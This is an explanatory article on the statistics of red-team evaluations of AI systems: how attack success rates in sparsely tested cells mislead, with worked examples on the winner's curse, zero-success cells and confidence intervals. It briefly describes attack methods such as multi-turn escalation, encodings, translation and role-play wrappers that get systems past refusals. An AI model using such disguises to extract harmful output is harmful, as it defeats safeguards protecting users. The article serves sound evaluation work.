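# Estimating attack success in sparsely tested cells of red-team results

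## What a cell is and why many cells hold few trials

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what harmful behaviour an attacker could get from it. The attackers may be people, scripts or other AI models. They send the system harmful requests, usually disguised, and after each attempt a judge decides whether the system produced the harmful behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found this measure in 66 of them.

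A single attack success rate for a whole system gives a developer little to act on, so red-team reports break the rate down by kind of harm, attack and disguise, and show the results in a table or coloured heatmap. The table can have hundreds of entries, many based on only a handful of attempts. A reader deciding what to fix first will look for the highest rates, but those may be high only because a few of five attempts happened to succeed by chance.

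### The parts of a cell

A harm category describes what goes wrong if the attack works, such as the system giving instructions for a weapon or leaking private data. An attack type describes how the attacker goes about it. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, gives the example of a system that refuses a direct request for advice on looting a bank but answers the same request with its characters flipped. The harm is the same in both cases, but the method differs. Any harm can in principle go with any attack type, so the two make natural rows and columns.

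A transformation changes the form of a request. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a prompt and returns an altered version. Examples include Base64 (an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits), translation into another language, and a wrapper that asks the system to play a role. The paper distinguishes transformations from the attack type, which in its tests is a whole procedure for searching for a prompt that works. One such procedure, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. An attacker can run it in plain English or in translation, and those are two different tests.

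Papers define "attack" and "transformation" differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses "transformation" for any mapping from a plain harmful prompt to an attack prompt, which includes much of what others call the attack. Some benchmarks classify encodings and role-play as attacks and have no separate category for transformations. Anyone comparing two tables has to check which definitions apply to each.

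A cell is one combination of harm category, attack type and transformation. If the red team tested several systems, the system is also part of the combination. For example, one cell might cover phishing requests translated into Welsh and made with the Crescendo attack. If k of a cell's n trials succeed, its observed success rate is k/n.

What counts as a trial also varies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a single prompt as the unit for a fixed benchmark, but for adaptive red teaming the unit can be a whole campaign. Dheekonda and colleagues ran 674 attacks on one system, which contained 7,727 trials because each attack repeatedly queried its target and revised the prompt. Three successes in five could therefore mean five prompts or five long campaigns. A success rate of 60% could also mean 3 out of 5 or 300 out of 500, so a table of percentages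 without counts is close to useless for the questions that follow. Some tools keep the necessary records. The framework in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) produces a success rate for each combination of harm and attack, and stores the original prompt, the transformed version, the response and the verdict for every attempt.

### The observed rate and the true rate

People run red-team exercises to learn how a system would behave on other prompts like the ones tested. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. They are only evidence for the claim that the treatment is better, which is about future patients. In the same way, an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying attack success probability, here called the true rate.

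A true rate is defined only for a stated population. Chouldechova and colleagues specify it with three things: a criterion for what counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals from which the test prompts come, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. Kaur makes the related point that a harm rate depends on the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling of prompts, as well as on the model.

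The criterion is the hardest of these to measure exactly, because a judge only approximates it. In the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a specified classifier, 35 a language model, 14 a search for refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, often in combination. A judge that errs in one direction biases the observed rate, and more trials reduce sampling error but not this bias.

### How far an observed rate can stray

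Suppose the true rate in a cell is p, and the red team runs n independent trials, each with the same chance p of success. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, the one that governs counts of heads in repeated coin tosses. Each trial is worth 1 or 0 and has variance p(1−p). The variances of n independent trials add up to np(1−p), and dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

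SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

With a true rate of 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is 4 percentage points at 100 trials, 8 points at 25 trials and 20 points at 4 trials. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. At 4 trials, the observed rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so it can't equal the true rate.

The standard error formula uses the true success rate, p, which is unknown, so people usually substitute the observed rate. This works well enough with many trials but can fail badly with few. For example, a cell with no successes in twelve trials gets an estimated standard error of exactly zero, even though twelve failures don't show that the true rate is zero. Better methods exist for small counts. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which may not be true of red-team trials that reuse the same few prompts.

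A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the whole test. It expresses sampling error as a range of plausible values, while the standard error gives only the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

A prior is the set of probabilities an analyst assigns to possible true rates before seeing the cell's trials, and a posterior is those probabilities updated on the trials. Kaur writes the update in terms of odds, multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probability under each. If an analyst thinks true rates of 20% and 10% are equally likely and then sees four attempts fail, the ratio is (0.8/0.9)⁴, or about 0.62, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 38%. Twelve straight failures would lower it to about 20%.

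The log-odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit. A statistical model can therefore add the effects of a harm category and an attack on this scale without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

### How crossing factors uses up trials

Each factor added to a table multiplies the number of cells. If a red team runs a fixed number of trials and splits the results by one more factor with five levels, the average cell has a fifth as many trials.

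The clearest large example comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for eight open-weight systems, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. It uses 264 seed prompts, which are plain harmful requests with no attack applied, 24 for each of 11 hazards (the paper's word for harm categories). It implements twelve attacks but scores only eleven, because the automated judge could not handle the other. All attacks are single text prompts, with no conversation.

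That design has 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of hazard and attack, which gives 968 cells across eight systems. If every attack transformed every seed, the benchmark would hold 23,232 attacked responses, but only 24 per cell, because each hazard has 24 seeds. Maple and colleagues keep the assignment of attacks to seeds secret, so 24 is only an upper limit. They also replaced invalid attack prompts with prompts from a different attack in the same category, and some cells may well hold fewer than 24. Splitting each cell evenly among five transformations would leave fewer than five prompts in each smaller cell.

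With 24 trials and a true rate near 19%, roughly the benchmark's overall rate under attack, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so anything from one success to eight would be unremarkable. Reducing the error to 2 points would take 384 prompts per cell and more than 370,000 responses in all. Besides the computing time, someone would have to find the seed prompts. Maple and colleagues screened about 12,000 public prompts on twelve systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. From these they took the 75 per hazard that the most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers chose 24 of the 75 by hand. They acknowledge that the result is not a random sample of each hazard. A cell therefore estimates the success rate for prompts that would pass this kind of screening, which may differ from the rate for weapons requests or privacy requests in general.

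Maple and colleagues publish hazard results pooled over all eight systems, but withhold each system's own results until they can attach margins of error. Their reasons include the small number of seeds and the error rate of their judge.

Smaller studies run out of trials after fewer splits. The 674 attacks of Dheekonda and colleagues covered three attack types and five transformations, or about 45 attacks per pair, and half that after a further split into the study's two broad harm areas. Their software offers more than 45 attacks, more than 450 transformations and 15 goal categories. Crossing all of them would give over 300,000 cells. Many of those combinations make no sense, such as an audio transformation against a text-only system, but no realistic budget would cover even a few trials in each of the rest. *AMT-X* (2026) spreads 42 attacks over six models and seven threat categories, so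 each model has at most seven observations and each category at most six. The paper describes these counts as too small for confidence intervals or significance tests and asks readers to treat the breakdowns as "structured qualitative evidence". *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, divides 50 cases into seven categories. The smallest categories hold two to four cases, so a single changed outcome moves their rates by 25 to 50 percentage points.

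### A constructed example

The eight cells below are invented for illustration. They belong to one imaginary system, and each is a different combination of harm category, attack type and transformation. The last column gives the standard error a cell of that size would have if its true rate equalled the overall rate.

| Cell | Successes / trials | Observed rate | Standard error at a true rate of 18.7% |
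|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 / 120 | 20.0% | 3.6 points |
| B | 12 / 80 | 15.0% | 4.4 points |
| C | 9 / 40 | 22.5% | 6.2 points |
| D | 3 / 24 | 12.5% | 8.0 points |
| E | 6 / 20 | 30.0% | 8.7 points |
| F | 0 / 12 | 0.0% | 11.3 points |
| G | 3 / 5 | 60.0% | 17.4 points |
| H | 0 / 4 | 0.0% | 19.5 points |
| All | 57 / 305 | 18.7% | |

A heatmap would show G in bright red and F and H in the same green. But if the judge had marked one of G's three successes as a failure, G's rate would be 40%. H is even weaker evidence, because a cell with a true rate of 18.7% would show no successes in four trials about 44% of the time. For F, with twelve trials, that chance is about 8%, which is low but not negligible in a table where several cells could have shown no successes.

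Analysts could approach the question of whether G is really the weakest spot in this system, and whether F and H are safe, in four ways. One is to judge each cell on its own trials and report how wide the uncertainty is. Another is to use the other 300 trials to help estimate G's success rate. A third is to first ask how many alarming cells to expect by chance in a table of this size, and a fourth is to avoid ranking the cells by success rate at all.

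## How noisy cells mislead decisions about what to fix

A developer who sorts the constructed table by success rate will put cell G first, with three successes in five trials, and cells F and H last, with none. These are the three smallest cells, while the two largest, A and B, have rates close to the overall rate. Sampling error tends to produce this pattern even when the true rates are all the same.

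### Why small cells fill both ends of a table

Small cells have the largest standard errors, so their observed rates tend to be furthest from the true ones. If every cell had a true rate of 18.7%, a cell with 5 trials would have about a 24% chance of showing a rate of 40% or more. For a cell with 120 trials, the chance would be less than one in ten million. Small cells are also more likely to show a rate of zero, so they tend to appear at both the top and bottom of a ranking.

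Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, illustrates this with a map of kidney-cancer rates in US counties. The counties in the lowest tenth and the highest tenth both have small populations. Both groups are also mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. A county of 100 people with no deaths from the disease falls in the lowest group, and a single death would move it to the highest. Rates in small counties ranged from 0 to about 20 per 100,000, while the largest counties all had rates of about 5.

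Mistakes of this kind can be expensive. In the 1990s several American foundations began paying to split large schools into small ones, partly because small schools were so common among the top performers. Wainer estimates that the idea cost more than a billion dollars. He and a colleague checked reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools accounted for six of the 50 best, four times as many as their share of schools would predict, but also for nine of the 50 worst. Average scores in the grade they checked barely varied with school size. Gelman (2005) quotes a similar case from the economist Alex Tabarrok. North Carolina gave its top award for improvement to schools in the smallest tenth 27% of the time and to schools in the largest tenth about 1% of the time, and the worst schools were also among the smallest.

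In red-team results, too, the smallest categories often have the most extreme rates. Xiong and colleagues tested three agent systems that operate a computer, and attacks succeeded most often on all three in service disruption, a category of four cases: 100%, 75% and 75%, against overall rates of 54%, 24% and 28%. On Claude Opus 4.8, the three categories with ten or more cases had rates between 10% and 36%, while the zeros came from a category of six cases and a category of two. At that system's overall rate of 24%, all six attacks would fail about 19% of the time and both attacks in the smaller category would fail about 58% of the time, so neither zero is evidence of a strong defence. The service disruption result is harder to dismiss because it recurred on three systems, but all three were tested on the same four cases, so the agreement mostly shows that those four are easy to attack, and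 another four might not be. Xiong and colleagues ask for more cases before anyone compares these categories.

### A table in which every cell is the same

Cells of equal size can also mislead if there are enough of them. The MLCommons benchmark has 121 cells, one for each combination of hazard and attack. Suppose a system's true rate in every cell is 18.65%, the benchmark's overall rate under attack, and each cell gets 24 independent trials. No cell is then weaker than any other.

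The chance that one cell shows no successes is (1 − 0.1865)²⁴, or about 0.0071. The chance that all 121 cells show at least one success is (1 − 0.0071)¹²¹, or about 0.42. So there is a 58% chance that at least one cell shows no successes and looks like a perfect defence.

The same calculation applies to the highest cell. The binomial probability that a given cell has 10 or more successes is 0.0077, so the chance that none of the 121 cells reaches 10 is (1 − 0.0077)¹²¹, or about 0.39. The chance that a given cell reaches 11 is 0.0021, and the chance that none does is about 0.77. The probability that the highest cell has exactly 10 successes is therefore 0.77 − 0.39 = 0.38, which makes 10 the most likely maximum, ahead of 9 at 0.34.

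| Successes in 24 trials | Observed rate | Expected number of cells out of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 1–2 | 4–8% | 17.1 |
| 3–6 | 13–25% | 85.6 |
| 7–9 | 29–38% | 16.6 |
| 10 or more | 42% or more | 0.9 |

A heatmap of these results would typically have a worst cell at 42%, about 17 more cells near 30% or above, and a similar number below 10%. A reader could easily come up with an explanation for the pattern, such as role-play working especially well for privacy requests. If tested alone, the 42% cell would also be significantly above 18.65% by the usual standards, so some analysts adjust their tests for the number of cells in the table.

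This example shows how much variation a developer should expect between cells even when their true attack success rates are the same. Real tables also contain real differences, and the example doesn't measure how large those are.

### The winner's curse

The observed rate of a cell chosen before testing is correct on average. But choosing a cell because its observed rate was the highest favours cells whose rates came out too high by chance. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. In the table of identical cells, the highest observed rate averages about 41%, which is about 22 percentage points above the true rate.

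*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. If N cells have the same true rate and the same standard error, the highest one overstates its true rate on average by

SE × m_N

where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 cells m_N is about 1.5, and for 121 cells it is about 2.6. With a standard error of 8 points, the overestimate is about 12 points for 10 cells and 20 points for 121. (The exact figure of 22 is a little higher because binomial counts at a low rate have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution.) Splitting a table more finely makes things worse twice over, as it raises both the standard error and the number of cells.

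If the true rates differ, the winner's curse is weaker but remains. Let λ be the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from real differences. The average overestimate is then SE × √(1−λ) × m_N. Even if half the variance among the 121 cells were real, the top cell would still look about 14 points worse than it is. One method meant to remove this error is shrinkage, which pulls each rate towards a group average.

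In an example from the same source, ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder whose estimate is exactly right wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A red-team cell with thousands of trials is like that bidder. It will almost never have the highest measured rate in a table of small cells with similar true rates, even though its rate is the only one that deserves much trust.

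Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the curse on 14 public benchmarks that rank language models. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the benchmarks. They also estimated how much the published top scores overstate performance. The two largest estimates, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were for benchmarks with 50 tasks, and the smallest, 0.09 points, was for one with 988. Scores near the bottom of a ranking tend to understate performance. Even 50 tests would be a lot for a red-team cell, so errors in a heatmap are likely to be much larger.

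### Why a retest flatters a patch

Suppose the developer patches the system against the attack in the 42% cell, but the patch has no effect. The true rate is still 18.65%, so a retest of 24 trials will show a rate below 42% about 99% of the time, and 5 or fewer successes, at most half the original count, about 72% of the time. The developer will probably conclude that the patch worked.

This is regression to the mean. When people select something because its measurement was extreme, the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. The paper warns that the effect is easy to mistake for the benefit of a programme without a comparison group.

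Speed cameras are a well-studied example. Authorities tend to put them where there have recently been many accidents. In *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008), a University of Liverpool team reported that accidents fell by 50% on a plain before-and-after comparison, but by 19% after allowing for regression to the mean. Similarly, a patch that takes a cell from 42% to 10% could well have helped, but much less than that drop suggests.

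Transport Scotland says the problem can be avoided by measuring the "before" rate in a new period that starts after the decision to install a camera, but that this rarely happens because it means waiting three years. Red teams can do this much more easily, because they can keep the unpatched system and rerun it at any time. Once a developer has chosen a cell to fix, fresh trials on the old version give a baseline that the choice did not inflate. Testing both the old and new versions on new prompts also extends the comparison beyond the prompts that made the cell look bad. The developer can also retest some cells that looked equally bad but that the patch was not meant to affect. If their attack success rates fall by as much as the patched cell's, the patch probably accounts for little of the improvement.

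Something similar may have happened in the MLCommons benchmark, although nobody patched anything. Maple and colleagues kept only seed prompts that drew unsafe responses from at least two of twelve systems (16.7%). When they sent those seeds to the eight benchmark systems with no attack applied, only 11.08% of responses were unsafe. The eight systems may be safer than the twelve. But a prompt with a true unsafe rate of 5% would pass the two-in-twelve test about 12% of the time, and prompts that passed by chance would tend to draw fewer unsafe responses when used again.

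### Reading a zero as safety

The opposite mistake is to treat a cell with no successes as safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons about this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and recommended a simple rule: if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

The rule comes from finding the highest true success rate p at which n failures in a row would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30. Most red-team cells have fewer trials than that and need the exact formula. It gives an upper limit of 12% for zero successes in 24 trials, 22% for cell F with 12 trials, and 53% for cell H with 4, so H's result is compatible with half of all attacks succeeding.

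A false zero is also harder to discover than a false alarm. The developer will run more trials on a cell with a 60% success rate to check the fix, which will eventually expose the mistake. Nobody has much reason to retest a cell that looks safe, and if the next round of testing concentrates on the worst cells, the error could go unnoticed for a long time.

Published zeros do not always come with the counts needed to judge them. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a limited pilot of an AI browser agent. New defences had cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% on a test with 123 cases. On a separate "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%, but the announcement has no trial count for that set. The smallest number of trials that can produce 35.7% is 14, with 5 successes, and a zero in 14 trials has an upper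 limit of 19%. The same percentage could also come from 140 trials, in which case the limit would be 2%. Anthropic still kept the pilot to 1,000 users and said that it wanted to test a wider range of attacks.

Even with enough trials, a zero may not hold for stronger attacks. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in an evaluation dating from the pilot had succeeded against its newer models, including Claude Opus 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic retired the evaluation as too easy. On a harder one, built from attacks by professional red-teamers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded before safeguards were applied. Running the old evaluation ten times as often would not have revealed this, because it sampled from a weaker population of attacks.

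### The hazards that rose most in the MLCommons results

The hazard-level results of the MLCommons benchmark are a harder test, because they show a striking pattern and Maple and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for it. Each baseline rate comes from 192 responses (24 seeds sent to each of eight systems), and the published percentages all match whole numbers of responses out of 192.

| Hazard | Unsafe baseline responses | Baseline rate | Rate under attack | Rise in points |
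|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual Property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
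| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual Content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The two hazards with the lowest baseline rates have the two largest rises. Maple and colleagues attribute this to attacks disguising requests so that systems no longer recognise them. Systems usually refuse plain requests for hazards with low baselines, so attacks have more refusals to overcome there. Maple and colleagues also caution that a hazard with a high baseline has less room to rise.

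Noise in the baseline would push the table in the same direction. If Violent Crimes drew three unsafe responses by chance when six was typical, that moved it down the baseline ranking and added about 1.6 points to its rise, because the rise is the attack rate minus the baseline. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) explains this problem for medical studies. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs had reported that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest initial pressure, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

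Across the eleven hazards, the correlation of −0.91 between baseline and rise is no evidence for any particular explanation. The rise is the attack rate minus the baseline, and because the attack rates span only 8 points while the baselines span 19, the rise is mostly the baseline with its sign reversed. Two unrelated columns with the same spreads would give an expected correlation of about −0.93.

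A correction that Chiolero and colleagues recommend, due to Blomqvist, gives a rough idea of how much noise could account for. It starts from the slope of the rise on the baseline, which is −0.80 here: for each extra point of baseline, the rise is 0.80 points smaller. It then needs k, the share of the variance in the baselines that is measurement error, and computes

corrected slope = (slope + k) / (1 − k)

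The eleven baseline rates have a variance of about 39 squared points. If all 192 responses per hazard were independent, sampling error would contribute about 5 of those, so k would be 0.13 and the corrected slope would be −0.77. Noise would then explain very little. It would typically account for about one of the 15 points by which Violent Crimes rose.

The responses are not independent, though, since eight systems answered the same 24 prompts. Noise could produce the whole slope if k were 0.80, but the 192 responses would then have to carry only as much information as about 30 independent ones, with the eight systems agreeing on almost every seed. That seems unlikely for systems as different as these, but the published totals cannot rule it out. However, an unusually mild set of seeds would probably lower a hazard's attack rate as well as its baseline, and the part common to both cancels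 out of the rise. Blomqvist's correction assumes that the errors in the two rates are unrelated, so it may overstate the role of noise here.

Noise is therefore probably a small part of the pattern, but this doesn't settle whether Maple and colleagues are right about the rest. The main fact to explain is how similar the attack rates are across hazards, and a judge that wrongly flags a share of disguised but harmless exchanges could also bring those rates closer together.

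The choice of measure matters more than the noise for a developer deciding what to fix. Ranking by the size of the rise puts Violent Crimes first, while ranking by the rate under attack puts Intellectual Property first and Violent Crimes ninth of eleven.

MLCommons could separate the explanations better with the response records it holds. It could rank the hazards by their baseline rates on twelve of the seeds and calculate the rises from the other twelve. Chance errors in the baseline rates used for the ranking would then not affect the rises, although noise in the ranking would make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

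## The case for estimating each cell on its own

Only five trials in the constructed table tested cell G's combination of harm category, attack type and transformation. The other 300 tested different combinations, so an analyst who uses them to estimate G has to assume some resemblance between the cells. Estimating each cell only from its own trials, which is called no pooling, doesn't require that assumption.

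Estimating each cell on its own matters most when a cell really is unusual. Red teams look for the odd combination that gets past defences when everything else fails. Suppose a system refuses phishing requests unless they are in Welsh. A method that moves the Welsh cell's estimate towards those of the other cells will understate a real weakness, and may understate it by a lot if the cell has few trials. Estimates without pooling are also easy to check, because anyone can recompute one from k and n. A cell's estimate also stays the same if the red team later adds a thousand easy attacks elsewhere in the table.

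The drawback is that a small cell gets a very wide interval. On this view the width is correct, because five trials are not much evidence and readers should be able to see that.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make a similar argument in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* about benchmarks that are split into sub-tasks. Results from different sub-tasks do not come from the same distribution, so the size of the whole benchmark can't justify a method that needs a large sample. They conclude that analysts should treat each sub-task separately, with methods that work for small samples.

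### Four intervals for a single rate

In the formulas below, p̂ is the observed rate k/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks. It takes the standard error formula, puts the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate, and adds and subtracts z standard errors:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n)

It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title above), which says that averages of many independent trials approximately follow a normal distribution, and five trials are not many. No result from five trials produces a sensible Wald interval, according to a formula that Bowyer and colleagues give. Zero or five successes give an interval of zero width, and any other result gives one that extends below 0% or above 100%.

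The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it doesn't substitute the observed rate into the standard error. It tries each possible true rate p, calculates the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate is within z of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

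The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. If k is zero, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The fourth interval is Bayesian. If the analyst's prior treats all true rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior after k successes in n trials is Beta(1+k, 1+n−k). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, given that prior.

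| Method | F (0 / 12) | G (3 / 5) | H (0 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0–0% | 17–103% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 0–24% | 23–88% | 0–49% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–26% | 15–95% | 0–60% |
| Beta posterior | 0.2–25% | 22–88% | 0.5–52% |

The earlier limit of 53% for H was one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. The Clopper–Pearson limit here is 60% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at that end.

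The methods other than Wald agree fairly well, but their differences can matter. Wilson's interval for G lies entirely above the table's overall rate of 18.7%, while Clopper–Pearson's includes it. If G's true rate were 18.7%, three or more successes in five trials would occur 4.8% of the time, which is close to the usual 5% threshold for significance even before any adjustment for the other seven cells.

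When a cell has very few trials, its Beta posterior mean, (k+1)/(n+2), depends heavily on the prior. Neither H nor F had a success, but the mean is 17% for H and 7% for F because H's four trials moved the estimate less far from the prior. A developer who ranked cells by posterior mean would therefore be ranking them partly by how little they had been tested.

### How often the intervals are right

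Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

Wald intervals contained the true value too rarely at small sample sizes, and even at 100 trials the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts make by repeatedly resampling the observed trials, also performed poorly. Resampling a cell with no successes can never produce a success. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout, while Clopper–Pearson intervals contained it more often than that and so were wider. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian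 intervals.

The Bayesian interval did well partly because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Red-team cells probably have mostly low true rates, which don't fit that assumption. But when Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with a wrong prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the Wald intervals.

Wald intervals perform worse in newer simulations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, which gives more weight to the extremes where Wald fails. With 15 trials, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had already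 called Wald's coverage "chaotic" and recommended Wilson for small samples, or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior.

Many red-team cells have even fewer trials. For five trials and a true rate of 18.7%, the binomial formula gives coverage of 64% for Wald intervals, 95% for Wilson and over 99% for Clopper–Pearson.

Wilson is therefore a good default for showing uncertainty in a table. Clopper–Pearson may be better when a developer wants to claim that a rate is low, because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Wilson's coverage can fall below 95%, and was 91% in the worst of Arawjo's settings. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about a tenth wider on average, which seems a small drawback for a safety claim.

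All these calculations assume independent trials, which reused prompts can violate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this too, with groups of related questions such as several about one passage of text. Their model draws a separate success rate for each group from a shared distribution around an overall rate θ:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1−θ))

Here θₜ is the rate for group t, and a larger d means the groups are more alike. Only the Bayesian interval based on this model had the right coverage at every sample size.

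This fits awkwardly with their advice to treat sub-tasks separately. It does not strictly contradict that advice, because they used the model to estimate the overall rate θ, not the rate of each group. But the same model would also produce an estimate for each group that depends on the other groups' results, and a no-pooling approach rules out that kind of borrowing.

### What a clean cell proves

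A good interval matters most when a cell has no successes. The observed rate is zero, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in reliability engineering that calls zero an inadequate estimate for anyone who wants to avoid risk. The usual remedy is the rule of three, the upper limit of about 3/n that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons.

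The rule also works in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that a true rate is below p, a red team needs about 3/p trials without a success. The exact numbers are slightly lower:

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Before testing, a team that wants to call a cell safe should choose the attack success rate it needs to rule out. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) takes this approach when checking an AI evaluation method. The method raised no false alarms on 20 control components, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%. The paper accepts this because it had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, and it adds that the result doesn't mean the method has no false positives. Cell F would fall two trials short of meeting the same tolerance.

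Kaur gets the same numbers from the probability of false certification, which is the chance that an unsafe system passes every trial. At a harm rate of 1%, keeping that probability below 5% takes 299 trials. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that, but a system with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. In a cell with only 24 trials, a system with a 1% harm rate would pass every trial 79% of the time.

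Kaur also uses the odds update described earlier to work out how much a clean result should change somebody's beliefs. For an unacceptable harm rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, the likelihood ratio (the number that multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable rate) after n clean trials is

[(1−p_u)/(1−p_s)]ⁿ

Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and both seem equally likely at first. After 24 clean trials, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.89, and the probability of the higher rate has fallen from 50% to 47%. Halving the odds of the higher rate takes 138 clean trials, and reducing them tenfold takes 458. If the rates are ten times lower, at 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

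Clean results are weak evidence about rare harms because both hypotheses predict them. When p_u is small, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly −n(p_u − p_s), which is minus the difference between the numbers of successes that the two hypotheses predict. If one hypothesis predicts 0.24 successes and the other 0.12, seeing none is likely under both. Kaur calculates that if no one can run more than 100,000 trials, no clean result can halve the odds between a harm rate and half that rate once the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

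A single success can be much more informative. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both are equally likely at first, one success in 24 trials raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 64%. It also raises the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this lower limit is always zero when a sample contains no harmful output, and that getting a higher one takes a very large sample if the harm is rare.

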